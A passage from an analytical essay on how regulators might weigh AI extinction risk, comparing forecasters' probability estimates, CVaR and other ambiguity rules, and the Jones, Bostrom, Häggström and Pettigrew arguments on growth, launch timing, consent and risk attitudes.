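The two groups were closer in 2026, but this may not mean anyone changed their mind, since the panels differed and the 2022 expert figure came from only 30 people. The answers also depend heavily on how fast AI advances. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert in 2026 gave a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid.

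Forecasters disagree much less about smaller disasters. The same panel's median probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. This closer agreement doesn't help with estimating CVaR, which depends most on the largest disasters, where forecasters disagree most.

Medians also hide the disagreement within each group. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A follow-up project, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%.

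Some prominent individuals give higher figures over shorter periods. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a more than 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). This was his personal view, not Anthropic's, and he considered the risk from current models low (Financial Express, *‘AI could kill all humans’*). His figure is at least five times the 2026 panel's median expert estimate for 2050, even though the panel's estimate is for a much less severe event over a much longer period.

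The International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called a 10% probability within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate the probability. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks extinction is the most likely outcome, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

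Some survey results can't be used to calculate CVaR. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers how plausible it was that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% answered "very plausible" and 7.8% "not at all plausible". The 30.4% is a share of researchers, not a probability of catastrophe, and "a major risk" is vague.

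### Why the dual formula doesn't settle the dispute

The dual formula multiplies whatever probability it starts from, so it doesn't resolve disagreements about that probability. With α at 10%, the 2022 medians for extinction become 3.8% for superforecasters and 30% for experts, still a ratio of about eight. With α at 1%, they become 38% and 100%, and the ratio falls to 2.6 only because the experts' figure can't exceed 100%. Below an α of 0.38%, both figures are 100% and the ratio is 1.

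A regulator could instead choose α so that the pessimistic probability covers the rival view. The concerned group's 20% is about 167 times the sceptics' 0.12%, so setting α at 0.6% would raise the sceptics' figure to 20%. The choice of baseline would still matter, because the same α would raise the concerned group's figure to 100%.

*Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk* gives a more direct way to allow for errors in the baseline. Suppose the true chance of exceeding any given loss is at most ε higher than a model's estimate, where ε is below α, and b is the worst possible loss. The true CVaR then satisfies

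$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{true}) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\,b + \Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Big)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha-\varepsilon}(\text{model}).$$

If the model gives a 0.5% chance of extinction, α is 10% and ε is 2 percentage points, the bound is 2 billion deaths, which is the CVaR for a 2.5% chance of extinction. This allowance for error raises CVaR fivefold, on top of the pessimism already built into CVaR. When ε is at least α, the bound equals the worst possible loss. The concerned and sceptical groups are almost 20 points apart, so a regulator who started from the sceptics' figure and set ε large enough to cover the concerned group's figure would learn nothing from the bound with α at 10%.

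### Averaging over outcomes or over estimates

So far CVaR has averaged over the worst outcomes. A regulator worried about disagreement could average over the most pessimistic estimates instead. Suppose the regulator gives equal weight to five estimates of the chance of extinction: 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. Their mean is 12.2%. With α at 20%, the worst fifth of the estimates contains only the highest, so the pessimistic average is 50%.

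CVaR over outcomes multiplies the mean of 12.2% by five, which gives 61%, higher than any of the five estimates. This would be odd if the aim were to guard against choosing the wrong estimate, but it makes sense if the aim is to give extinction extra weight.

CVaR over outcomes is never lower than CVaR over estimates with the same α. This follows from the dual formula, in which both measures let the pessimist multiply the weight of a high estimate of extinction risk by up to 1/α, but CVaR over outcomes also lets the pessimist raise the chance of extinction within each estimate.

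The two measures respond differently to new evidence. If research led all five experts to agree on 12.2%, the average over the worst fifth of estimates would fall from 50% to 12.2%. CVaR over outcomes would stay at 61%, because it depends only on the mean estimate. The dual formula therefore gives the same result here whether or not the experts agree, even though it looks like a defence against uncertain probabilities.

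Buchak distinguishes attitudes to risk, which concern how much weight to give an outcome whose probability is known, from attitudes to ambiguity, which concern what to do when the probability is unclear. A person can have any combination of the two. To apply both, Buchak suggests evaluating a gamble under each set of probabilities, using the preferred attitude to risk, and then weighing up the results.

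In the example, CVaR over outcomes turns the five estimates into 0.05%, 0.5%, 5%, 50% and 100%. A regulator who was cautious about both outcomes and estimates would use the worst fifth of these, which is 100%, and so treat extinction as certain. A regulator who was cautious only about outcomes could average the five results and get 31%. This is about half of the 61% from averaging the estimates first, because the highest estimate reaches the 100% cap when CVaR is applied to it separately. A rule that combines expert estimates with CVaR therefore has to specify which step comes first.

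### Other rules for ambiguous probabilities

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility, a rule that scores each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions and chooses the option with the highest score. CVaR over outcomes is a special case, with utility equal to minus the loss and with the set that the dual formula describes. But the rule works with any suitable set, so a regulator could use the experts' own distributions. With the five estimates, the regulator would treat the probability of extinction as 50%.

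Maxmin uses the most pessimistic estimate, however little support it has. If the regulator added a sixth estimate of 99% and gave it a weight of 1%, maxmin would move from 50% to 99%, while the average over the worst fifth of estimates would move only to about 52%. Under maxmin, the most important decision is therefore whose estimates to admit. Buchak describes a softer version that mixes the best and worst expected utilities. If the most optimistic of the original five estimates gets a quarter of the weight and the most pessimistic gets three quarters, extinction is treated as 37.5% likely.

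Smooth ambiguity aversion, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji set out in 2005, uses every estimate. Write Eⱼ for the expected loss under estimate j and wⱼ for that estimate's weight. The rule replaces the disputed risk with the loss

$$\phi^{-1}\Big(\sum_j w_j\,\phi(E_j)\Big),$$

where φ is an increasing function that curves upwards, so that high expected losses count for more than their weight. If φ squares each expected loss, the five estimates give 22.8%. Smaller changes to any of them would also change the result, whereas the worst-fifth average responds only to the highest. But φ is as hard to choose as the weights in a spectral risk measure.

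Another approach, which Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed in economics, starts from one baseline and considers all distributions whose relative entropy from it is at most η:

$$\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} \le \eta.$$

Relative entropy measures how far q has moved from p, and it sets no fixed limit on how much any one probability can be multiplied. With η at about 0.071, a 0.5% chance of extinction counts as 5%, the same as under CVaR with α at 10%. But the superforecasters' 2022 median rises from 0.38% to about 4.5% and the experts' from 3% to about 11.3%, so the experts' figure is only 2.5 times the superforecasters'.

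Relative entropy therefore narrows the gap between the groups by raising low estimates much more than high ones. With the same η, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would count as almost 0.9%. A regulator could end up treating very remote possibilities as serious ones.

The next table compares the rules when the five experts disagree and when they all settle on the same mean.

| Rule | Five different estimates | All five at 12.2% |
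|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion, squared losses | 22.8% | 12.2% |
| Relative entropy around the mean, η = 0.071 | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| Lowest estimate weighted 25%, highest 75% | 37.5% | 12.2% |
| Worst fifth of estimates | 50% | 12.2% |
| Maxmin over the estimates | 50% | 12.2% |
| CVaR over outcomes, α = 20% | 61.1% | 61.1% |

If the reason for caution is that experts disagree, a rule whose result changes once they agree seems better. CVaR over outcomes is easier to defend if the reason is that extinction deserves extra weight even when its probability is known.

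### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

All of these rules require someone to estimate probabilities. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments shouldn't base policy on such estimates. The essay considers three possible sources for them. Past observations don't help, because nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Theory can predict the effects of an asteroid impact, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and loss of control. That leaves personal judgment, which the essay dismisses as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

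A further argument is about legitimacy. Restricting the open release of AI models, for example, burdens people who may reasonably reject the forecast behind the restriction, and a government ought to be able to tell them where the number came from. The essay also suggests that the published estimates are probably too high, since people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. It recommends policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

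Dividing a doubtful estimate by α doesn't make it easier to justify, so CVaR is unlikely to reassure someone who objected to the original estimate. The essay contrasts policymakers who put the chance of extinction at 0.01% with others who put it at 1%. With α at 1%, CVaR is 80 million deaths for the first group and 8 billion for the second.

One reader replied to the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either, and that policies should also do good if the risk turns out to be high. This seems right. A regulator who has to approve or refuse a plan can't avoid judging the risk by declining to name a probability. Allowing every plan until someone proves it dangerous means accepting whatever risk nobody has yet proved, while requiring proof of safety first means treating that risk as too high.

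But acting on some estimate doesn't require choosing a precise one. Even the lowest of the five estimates, 0.01%, is 80 times the 1.25 in a million that a CVaR limit of a million deaths permits with α at 1%, so the regulator would refuse the plan whichever expert was right. Disagreement matters when the limit falls between the estimates. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million, just within the limit, and the median expert put it at 200 in a million. (These forecasts covered all AI, so a single developer's share would be smaller.)

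Another reader's comment on the essay points out that forecasts of extinction rarely specify which precautions they assume, and that making AI controllable is already part of making a useful product. A regulator needs to know how much a particular plan or safeguard would change the risk. The 2026 panel's separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress come closer to providing this, but they compare two whole futures rather than two decisions about one AI system.

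Some critics would rather study particular routes to disaster than argue about the odds of extinction. An essay in the Breakthrough Journal criticises a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, for setting aside nuclear war because there aren't enough warheads to kill everyone, even though hundreds of millions might die. Studying such routes would improve a CVaR estimate, which also depends on the probabilities of lesser catastrophes. But a 0.1% chance of extinction contributes as many expected deaths as an 8% chance of a war that kills 100 million. A regulator who left extinction out because nobody could estimate it would in effect set its probability to zero, and the dual formula would keep it at zero whatever the tail fraction.

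## The benefits of advanced AI in rules that look at the tail

Refusing a plan can also leave people worse off, because advanced AI might cure diseases, make people much richer or prevent other disasters. CVaR gives these benefits little or no weight. Suppose a plan has a 2% chance of causing extinction and otherwise leads to a cure for cancer. With α at 1%, the worst 1% of outcomes are all extinction, so CVaR is 8 billion deaths with or without the cure, and doubling economic growth as well wouldn't change it.

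A regulator who minimised CVaR would choose whichever plan had the mildest tail, however poor the rest of its outcomes. If only harms count as losses, a useless plan with a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction beats a plan that would otherwise cure every disease but has a two-in-a-billion chance of extinction, and doing nothing beats both. Counting each life saved as a loss of −1 helps only when catastrophe doesn't fill the whole tail. With a 0.5% chance of extinction, the other half of a 1% tail contains the least beneficial of the remaining cases, and saving more lives in those cases lowers CVaR.

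### A limit or a penalty

There are two standard ways to bring benefits back in. Write B for the benefit and L for the harm. The regulator can maximise expected benefit subject to a CVaR limit,

$$\max\; E[B] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)\le C,$$

or subtract a penalty for tail risk,

$$\max\; E[B]-\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L),$$

where λ is zero or more. Both are called mean-risk objectives. The next table gives three invented policies, with α at 1%.

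| Policy | Expected lives saved | Chance of extinction | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow | 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 80 million |
| Fast | 300 million | 1 in 1,000 | 800 million |

Under the first rule, the choice is Halt if the limit is below 80 million deaths, Slow if it is at least 80 million but below 800 million, and Fast if it is 800 million or more. Under the second rule, the choice depends on λ. The scores below are in millions of lives.

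| λ | Halt | Slow | Fast | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 92 | 220 | Fast |
| 0.5 | 0 | 60 | −100 | Slow |
| 1.5 | 0 | −20 | −900 | Halt |

The choice flips from Fast to Slow at a λ of about 0.28, and from Slow to Halt at 1.25.

Whoever sets λ decides how many lives saved make up for one expected death in a catastrophe. CVaR here is 100 times expected deaths, so a λ of 0.28 weighs each expected death as much as 28 lives saved, and a λ of 1.25 as much as 125. If α were 10%, the same values of λ would mean 2.8 and 12.5 lives, so nobody can choose λ sensibly without knowing α.

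Setting the limit means deciding how bad a tail must be before no benefit can justify it. If Fast saved 3 billion lives instead of 300 million, a limit of 100 million deaths would still rule it out, whereas a λ of 0.5 would now favour it. A practical advantage of the limit is that benefits and harms needn't be measured in the same unit. But a plan gains nothing from being safer than the limit requires. A plan that saves 101 million lives with a CVaR of 99 million deaths beats one that saves 100 million with a CVaR of 1 million.

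The two rules can also differ in which policies they can select. If a fourth policy saves 150 million lives and has a CVaR of 400 million, a limit of 500 million selects it, but no value of λ does, because either Slow or Fast always scores higher.

Once CVaR saturates, the penalty no longer rises with the probability of extinction. Suppose one plan has a 2% chance of extinction and saves 2 billion lives in expectation, while another has a 20% chance and saves 3 billion. Both have a CVaR of 8 billion, so they receive the same penalty and the second plan scores higher. But the second plan saves only 1 billion more lives and causes 1.44 billion more expected deaths. Subtracting expected deaths from the benefit before applying the penalty would correct this.

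### What to compare the losses with

The example treats a halt as perfectly safe, but it may not be. Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also kill everyone, and AI might help prevent them. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, attributes to five speakers the argument that advanced AI is more likely to save humanity from destroying itself than to destroy it.

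Suppose the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.5% without advanced AI, and that AI would cut this to 0.1% but add a 0.2% chance of causing extinction itself.

| Losses counted | CVaR without AI | CVaR with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths caused by AI, with today's world taken as safe | 0 | 1.6 billion |
| Deaths in catastrophes from any cause | 4 billion | 2.4 billion |

Developing AI looks worse than doing without it on the first line and better on the second, although the probabilities are the same.

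Measuring losses against a world without AI sounds like a way to settle this, but it has two possible meanings. A regulator could subtract one CVaR from the other, which gives −1.6 billion, an improvement. Or the regulator could first work out how many more people die with AI than without it in each case, and then take the CVaR of those differences. AI kills everyone in 0.2% of cases where they would otherwise have lived, and saves everyone in 0.4%. The worst 1% of cases contains all of the former and none of the latter, so CVaR is +1.6 billion. Subadditivity guarantees that the second method never gives a lower figure than the first:

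$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L_{\text{AI}})\le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L_{\text{AI}}-L_{\text{none}})+\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L_{\text{none}}).$$

Someone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one might prefer the second method, but a regulator who only wants fewer people to die in catastrophes should compare the totals.

If the losses without AI were certain, translation invariance would make the two methods agree.

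A count of deaths from all causes could also include ordinary ones. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, puts these at 170,000 a day, or about 620 million over ten years. Nearly everyone now alive will die within a century anyway, so a count of deaths among them over that period would hardly distinguish extinction from ordinary mortality. A regulator who wants to include ordinary deaths over long periods has to count years of life instead.

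### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the economist Charles Jones works out how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for economic growth. He maximises expected utility and uses no tail measure. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the article as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024).

In the simpler of the working paper's two models, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year of use but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society should keep using it as long as

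$$\delta\, v(c) \le g,$$

where δ is the yearly risk, g is the growth rate and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because life becomes more valuable and extra consumption matters less. Society should stop when v reaches 10.

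How long people should use the AI depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, they should use it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. At a yearly risk of 2%, they shouldn't start in either case. Jones says the yearly risks are made up for illustration.

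In the second model, AI poses a one-off risk and may also lower death rates. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

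When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because utility has a ceiling that rich people are already near. Longer life justifies far more risk, because it and extinction both affect how long people live. Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI only raises consumption, but raises it if AI also halves the death rate. With infinite consumption, the acceptable risk in that second case rises above 90%, because all later generations would live longer too.

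All of these figures are above the 1 in 800,000 chance of extinction that the earlier CVaR limit of a million deaths allowed. Even the 1.9% in the table is about 15,000 times higher. Part of the gap comes from how Jones treats shared risk. His planner is indifferent between a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. CVaR at a 1% tail fraction is 8 billion deaths for the chance of extinction and 800 million for the certain deaths. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two are different, and that accounting for this could lead to more cautious cut-offs.

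### Jones on spending to reduce the risk

A later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), assumes AI is coming anyway and examines how much to spend on safety. At the usual American figure of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per head.

In the main version of the model, there is a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. This version gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If a group of future people equal in number to today's population also counts, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of GDP a year.

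The answer is sensitive to these guesses. If the initial risk were 0.1%, or spending were a fifth as effective, the best amount would be zero. Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including initial risks from zero to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs.

Jones also considers an initial risk of 2%. The best policy is then to spend 23.2% of GDP a year on safety, which lowers the risk to 1.2%. CVaR at a 1% tail fraction would stay at 8 billion deaths however much was spent, because the model doesn't allow the risk to fall below 1%. Someone who minimised CVaR would therefore spend nothing on safety.

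### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. He considers only people now alive. Without superintelligence they have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, a launch raises average life expectancy when

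$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

which means any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%. Valuing years less the further off they are also lowers it considerably. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 97% becomes about 44%.

A cut-off of 97% applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. Waiting may be better than either, because researchers can make the system safer in the meantime. Write m₀ for the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ for the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and r for the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

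$$\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}.$$

The waiting times below come from the tables in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, without discounting.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is at most | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

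In more elaborate versions of the model, the best strategy is often to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years so that researchers can study the actual system. Bostrom stresses that the results don't by themselves support any particular policy. The model leaves out future generations, whose interests could justify much longer delays.

The model also seems to exaggerate the harm of a short wait. At a death rate of 1/40, 200 million of today's 8 billion people would die in the first year, but the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million. Most people with 40 years left are very unlikely to die next year. Using today's actual death rate in the formula lowers the 18.6% in the table to about 6%, although the figure would rise as the present population aged.

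CVaR would be much stricter, even if outcomes are measured in years of life. Suppose a person would certainly live 40 more years without superintelligence. If the launch risk x is below 1%, the worst 1% of cases after a launch includes some with no further life and some with 1,400 more years, for an average of 1,400 × (1 − x/0.01) years. This average exceeds 40 only if x is below 0.97%, a hundredth of Bostrom's cut-off.

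### Who may accept the risk

In the surgery comparison, the same patient faces the risk of death and the chance of a cure, and consents to the operation. A launch would be more like operating on everyone at once. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, but it seems plausible.

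Averages leave out large differences between people. If superintelligence added 20 years to every life, someone with 8 years left would gain on average from a launch with a risk below 71%. For someone with 60 years left, the cut-off would be 25%. A launch with a 50% risk would help the first person at the second's expense. Bostrom recognises this conflict and says the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. He also argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour launching sooner.

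Many people whom advanced AI might have saved would die during a halt they never agreed to. This is a serious reply to the demand for consent, but it doesn't make halting equivalent to risking extinction. Extinction is irreversible, whereas a society can end a halt, though too late for those who have died.

Häggström's earlier paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), describes a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising drawbridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. The example is persuasive when the alternative to launching advanced AI is a delay, but less so when the alternative is never launching, as in Bostrom's comparison, because the passengers then stand to lose far more than five minutes. Beth Barnes, who heads the AI evaluation organisation METR, also compares launching with delay. The Irish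 Times' *'You should freak out'* quotes her as expecting most people to agree that getting AI's benefits sooner isn't worth "whole number percentage risks" of destroying civilisation.

Others have reached different conclusions about risks of this size. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, though it calls any such estimate very speculative. It also finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks, so a developer's fear of death does little to protect everyone else. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would give up some beneficial AI capabilities, on the grounds that racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous.

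Häggström objects mainly to developers deciding for everyone else how much risk the benefits of AI justify, so someone who accepts his objection can still count those benefits. In a mean-risk rule, whoever sets λ or the limit makes that decision. A majority vote on either would meet his demand, but the outvoted minority would still bear the risk.

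## Outcomes worse than extinction

Some futures could be worse than extinction, which the examples so far have treated as the worst possible loss. For instance, most people might live in unremitting pain for a billion years. A death toll can't measure this, just as it can't measure disempowerment. On a scale that measures welfare and counts future people, such a future can be a greater loss than extinction, and it then lies at the worst end of the tail.

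### How a tail average can favour extinction

Suppose there is a 50% chance of a long happy future, a 49% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of a long miserable future. Let the loss be −100 for the happy future, 0 for extinction and 100 for the miserable future. (The choice of zero point doesn't affect the comparison.) The next table shows the effect of halving the chance of survival, or reducing it to zero, when α is 1%.

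| Happy | Extinct | Miserable | CVaR | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49% | 1% | 100 | −49 |
| 25% | 74.5% | 0.5% | 50 | −24.5 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Halving the chance of survival also halves the chance of misery. Extinction then takes up the other half of the tail, so CVaR falls from 100 to 50. Certain extinction reduces it to zero. A regulator who minimised CVaR would therefore choose certain extinction over a 50% chance of a long happy future. Ranking the three rows by expected loss gives the opposite order. As with the cure for cancer, making the happy future better wouldn't change CVaR.

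### Pettigrew's argument

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew reaches a similar result with a different risk-averse rule in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024). He challenges longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to make humanity's future long and good. Longtermists usually argue that pursuing these priorities maximises expected value. Pettigrew accepts how they value outcomes but not their rule for choosing under risk.

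The values and probabilities below come from a 2022 preprint of the same paper. One unit of value is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure. The last column applies Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility with r(p) = p^1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy (10 billion people for a billion years) | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
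| Middling | 10¹¹ | 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

A donor can give to the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or to the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity and raises that chance by the same amount. The probabilities of the other futures change in proportion. The Happy Future Fund adds about a billion years of extraordinarily happy life in expectation.

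The risk-averse rule reverses this. Happiness is 100 times as likely as misery, but misery gets almost five times as much weight. The Happy Future Fund makes both more likely, so it lowers the risk-weighted value by about 9 million units, while the Quiet End Foundation raises it by about the same amount. Pettigrew claims this result for exponents above 1.5, although about 1.41 is enough with these numbers. An exponent of 1.5 isn't extreme, since someone with it would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species of bird about as much as seeing 35 for certain.

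CVaR also favours the Quiet End Foundation, and increasing the tail fraction α hardly helps. The long happy future makes up only the best 0.001% of cases, so CVaR excludes it unless α is above 99.999%. An equal mixture of expected loss and CVaR at a 1% tail fraction, which handled large risks of extinction better than CVaR alone, only slightly favours the Happy Future Fund here.

In an earlier draft, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), Pettigrew lists the premises, which are roughly these:

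1. The morally correct choice is the one that the correct decision theory recommends, with morality supplying some of its inputs.
2. The correct decision theory is risk-weighted expected utility.
3. A person should use their own reasonable probabilities, the moral values of the outcomes, and an attitude to risk that combines those of everyone affected, with extra weight for the more cautious.
4. With these inputs, donating to hasten extinction scores higher than doing nothing or donating to prevent it.

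On this argument, everyone should donate to the Quiet End Foundation, even people who enjoy risk. A weaker version uses donors' own attitudes to risk and applies only to those who are at least moderately risk-averse.

Pettigrew offers this as a challenge, not as advice. In the published abstract, he expects many readers to take the conclusion as a sign that something is wrong with the ethical theory or the values behind it, but he remains agnostic. In the draft, he hopes the argument contains a mistake but isn't satisfied that he has found one.

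The result might be avoided if happy people would create art and science whose value has no equally bad counterpart in a miserable future. Making the long happy future three times as valuable would be enough to reverse the result with an exponent of 1.5, but with an exponent of 2 it would have to be about 900 times as valuable. Pettigrew finds such changes a little ad hoc.

### Buchak's default to caution

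According to the third premise, people should set aside their own attitude to risk. Pettigrew defends this with a case in which eight hikers are roped together on a dangerous mountain. All eight agree on the probabilities and on how good or bad each outcome would be, but three would rather turn back and five would rather go on. The leader has no time to consult them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because a fall would badly injure everyone, including the three who wouldn't have taken the risk.

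*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) builds on Buchak's principle that when choosing for another person, we should use their attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason". Mogensen describes Buchak's example of an acquaintance with an injury that might be a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would completely cure a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would leave moderate pain in a spasm and mild pain in a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks we should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

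Buchak's reason is that nobody should be able to complain that we took a risk they would have refused. If most people prefer chocolate ice cream, that is a reason to buy it for someone whose taste we don't know. But if most people would accept a gamble and a sizeable minority would refuse it, she thinks the majority's view isn't a strong enough reason to gamble on someone else's behalf.

Buchak suggests that it is reasonable to care about the worse half of outcomes five times as much as the better half, but not much more. That corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6, which is more cautious than Pettigrew's argument requires. Since we don't know future people's attitudes to risk, Buchak concludes that decisions mainly affecting them should be very risk-avoidant, and applies this to climate policy.

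Pettigrew finds the default too strict because it would rule out a gamble even if the other person had only a one-in-a-million chance of refusing it. He also thinks it is acceptable for a government to build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people consider them too dangerous. His own version gives cautious people extra weight but not a veto, and applies only when someone could be harmed.

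Risk aversion sometimes favors preventing extinction. Pettigrew reports that Buchak used the same theory in a 2019 lecture to argue that we should spend money on reducing the chance of extinction rather than on improving people's health today. Buchak also argued that we should choose improving health today over increasing the chance of a wonderful future.

### Whose attitude to risk should count?

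Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that we have much reason to adopt other people's attitudes to risk. If an attitude to risk is just someone's personal view of how to pursue their goals, we can promote their interests without sharing it. They make an exception for legal proxies and elected representatives. Their objection therefore applies more strongly to a private donor than to a government, though a government represents only people who already exist.

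A different problem arises if attitudes to risk do reflect people's interests. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh construct two policies with the same chances of producing the same pattern of benefits, which differ only in who gets which benefit. Two people with the same risk-averse attitude both prefer the first policy, yet an impartial policymaker would have no reason to choose it over the second.

Another explanation they offer for the hikers' case is that the leader should avoid exposing people to serious harm without their consent. This explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the doctor doesn't know the patient's attitude to risk. It also explains why we may give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash. Pettigrew has to restrict his principle to harmful choices to get the raffle case right, so the appeal to consent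 seems more natural.

Mogensen's main objection concerns how to combine people's risk attitudes. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 5, and a coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Both have the risk function r(p) = p², so each values the toss at 11/4 = 2.75 and would rather keep 5. But the toss would certainly raise total welfare from 10 to 11. Respecting their attitudes therefore seems to require leaving things as they are, while anyone who cares only about total welfare must toss the coin.

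Pettigrew combines everyone's attitudes into one and applies it to total welfare, so his rule requires tossing the coin. He replies that any plausible rule for maximising total welfare must do the same. Mogensen claims only that respect for people's attitudes can't be the reason for a rule that overrides what both of them want, not that tossing the coin is wrong. This is a serious problem for the third premise, because that respect made it attractive.

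### When the choice affects who exists

Combining attitudes to risk is even harder when a decision affects who will be born. In an example from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, a couple can have a child now, who has an even chance of being very happy or very unhappy and will grow up risk-averse. Or they can wait and have a different child, who is certain to be fairly satisfied but will grow up to love risk. Whichever child they have, that child's attitude to risk implies that they should have made the other choice.

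Judging each option by the attitude of the child it would produce doesn't work well either. Suppose the gamble is the same wherever the couple live, but a child in the suburbs would become risk-averse and one in the city would become risk-seeking. By this standard, the couple should choose the city even if life there is slightly worse for the child, just because a child who likes risk would value the gamble more.

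Pettigrew's partial answer is that a gamble should be ruled out if every population that might exist would reject it. Most people today are risk-averse, and he expects this to continue. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that every possible population would be risk-averse, and note that differences in how risk-averse people are would raise the same puzzles again.

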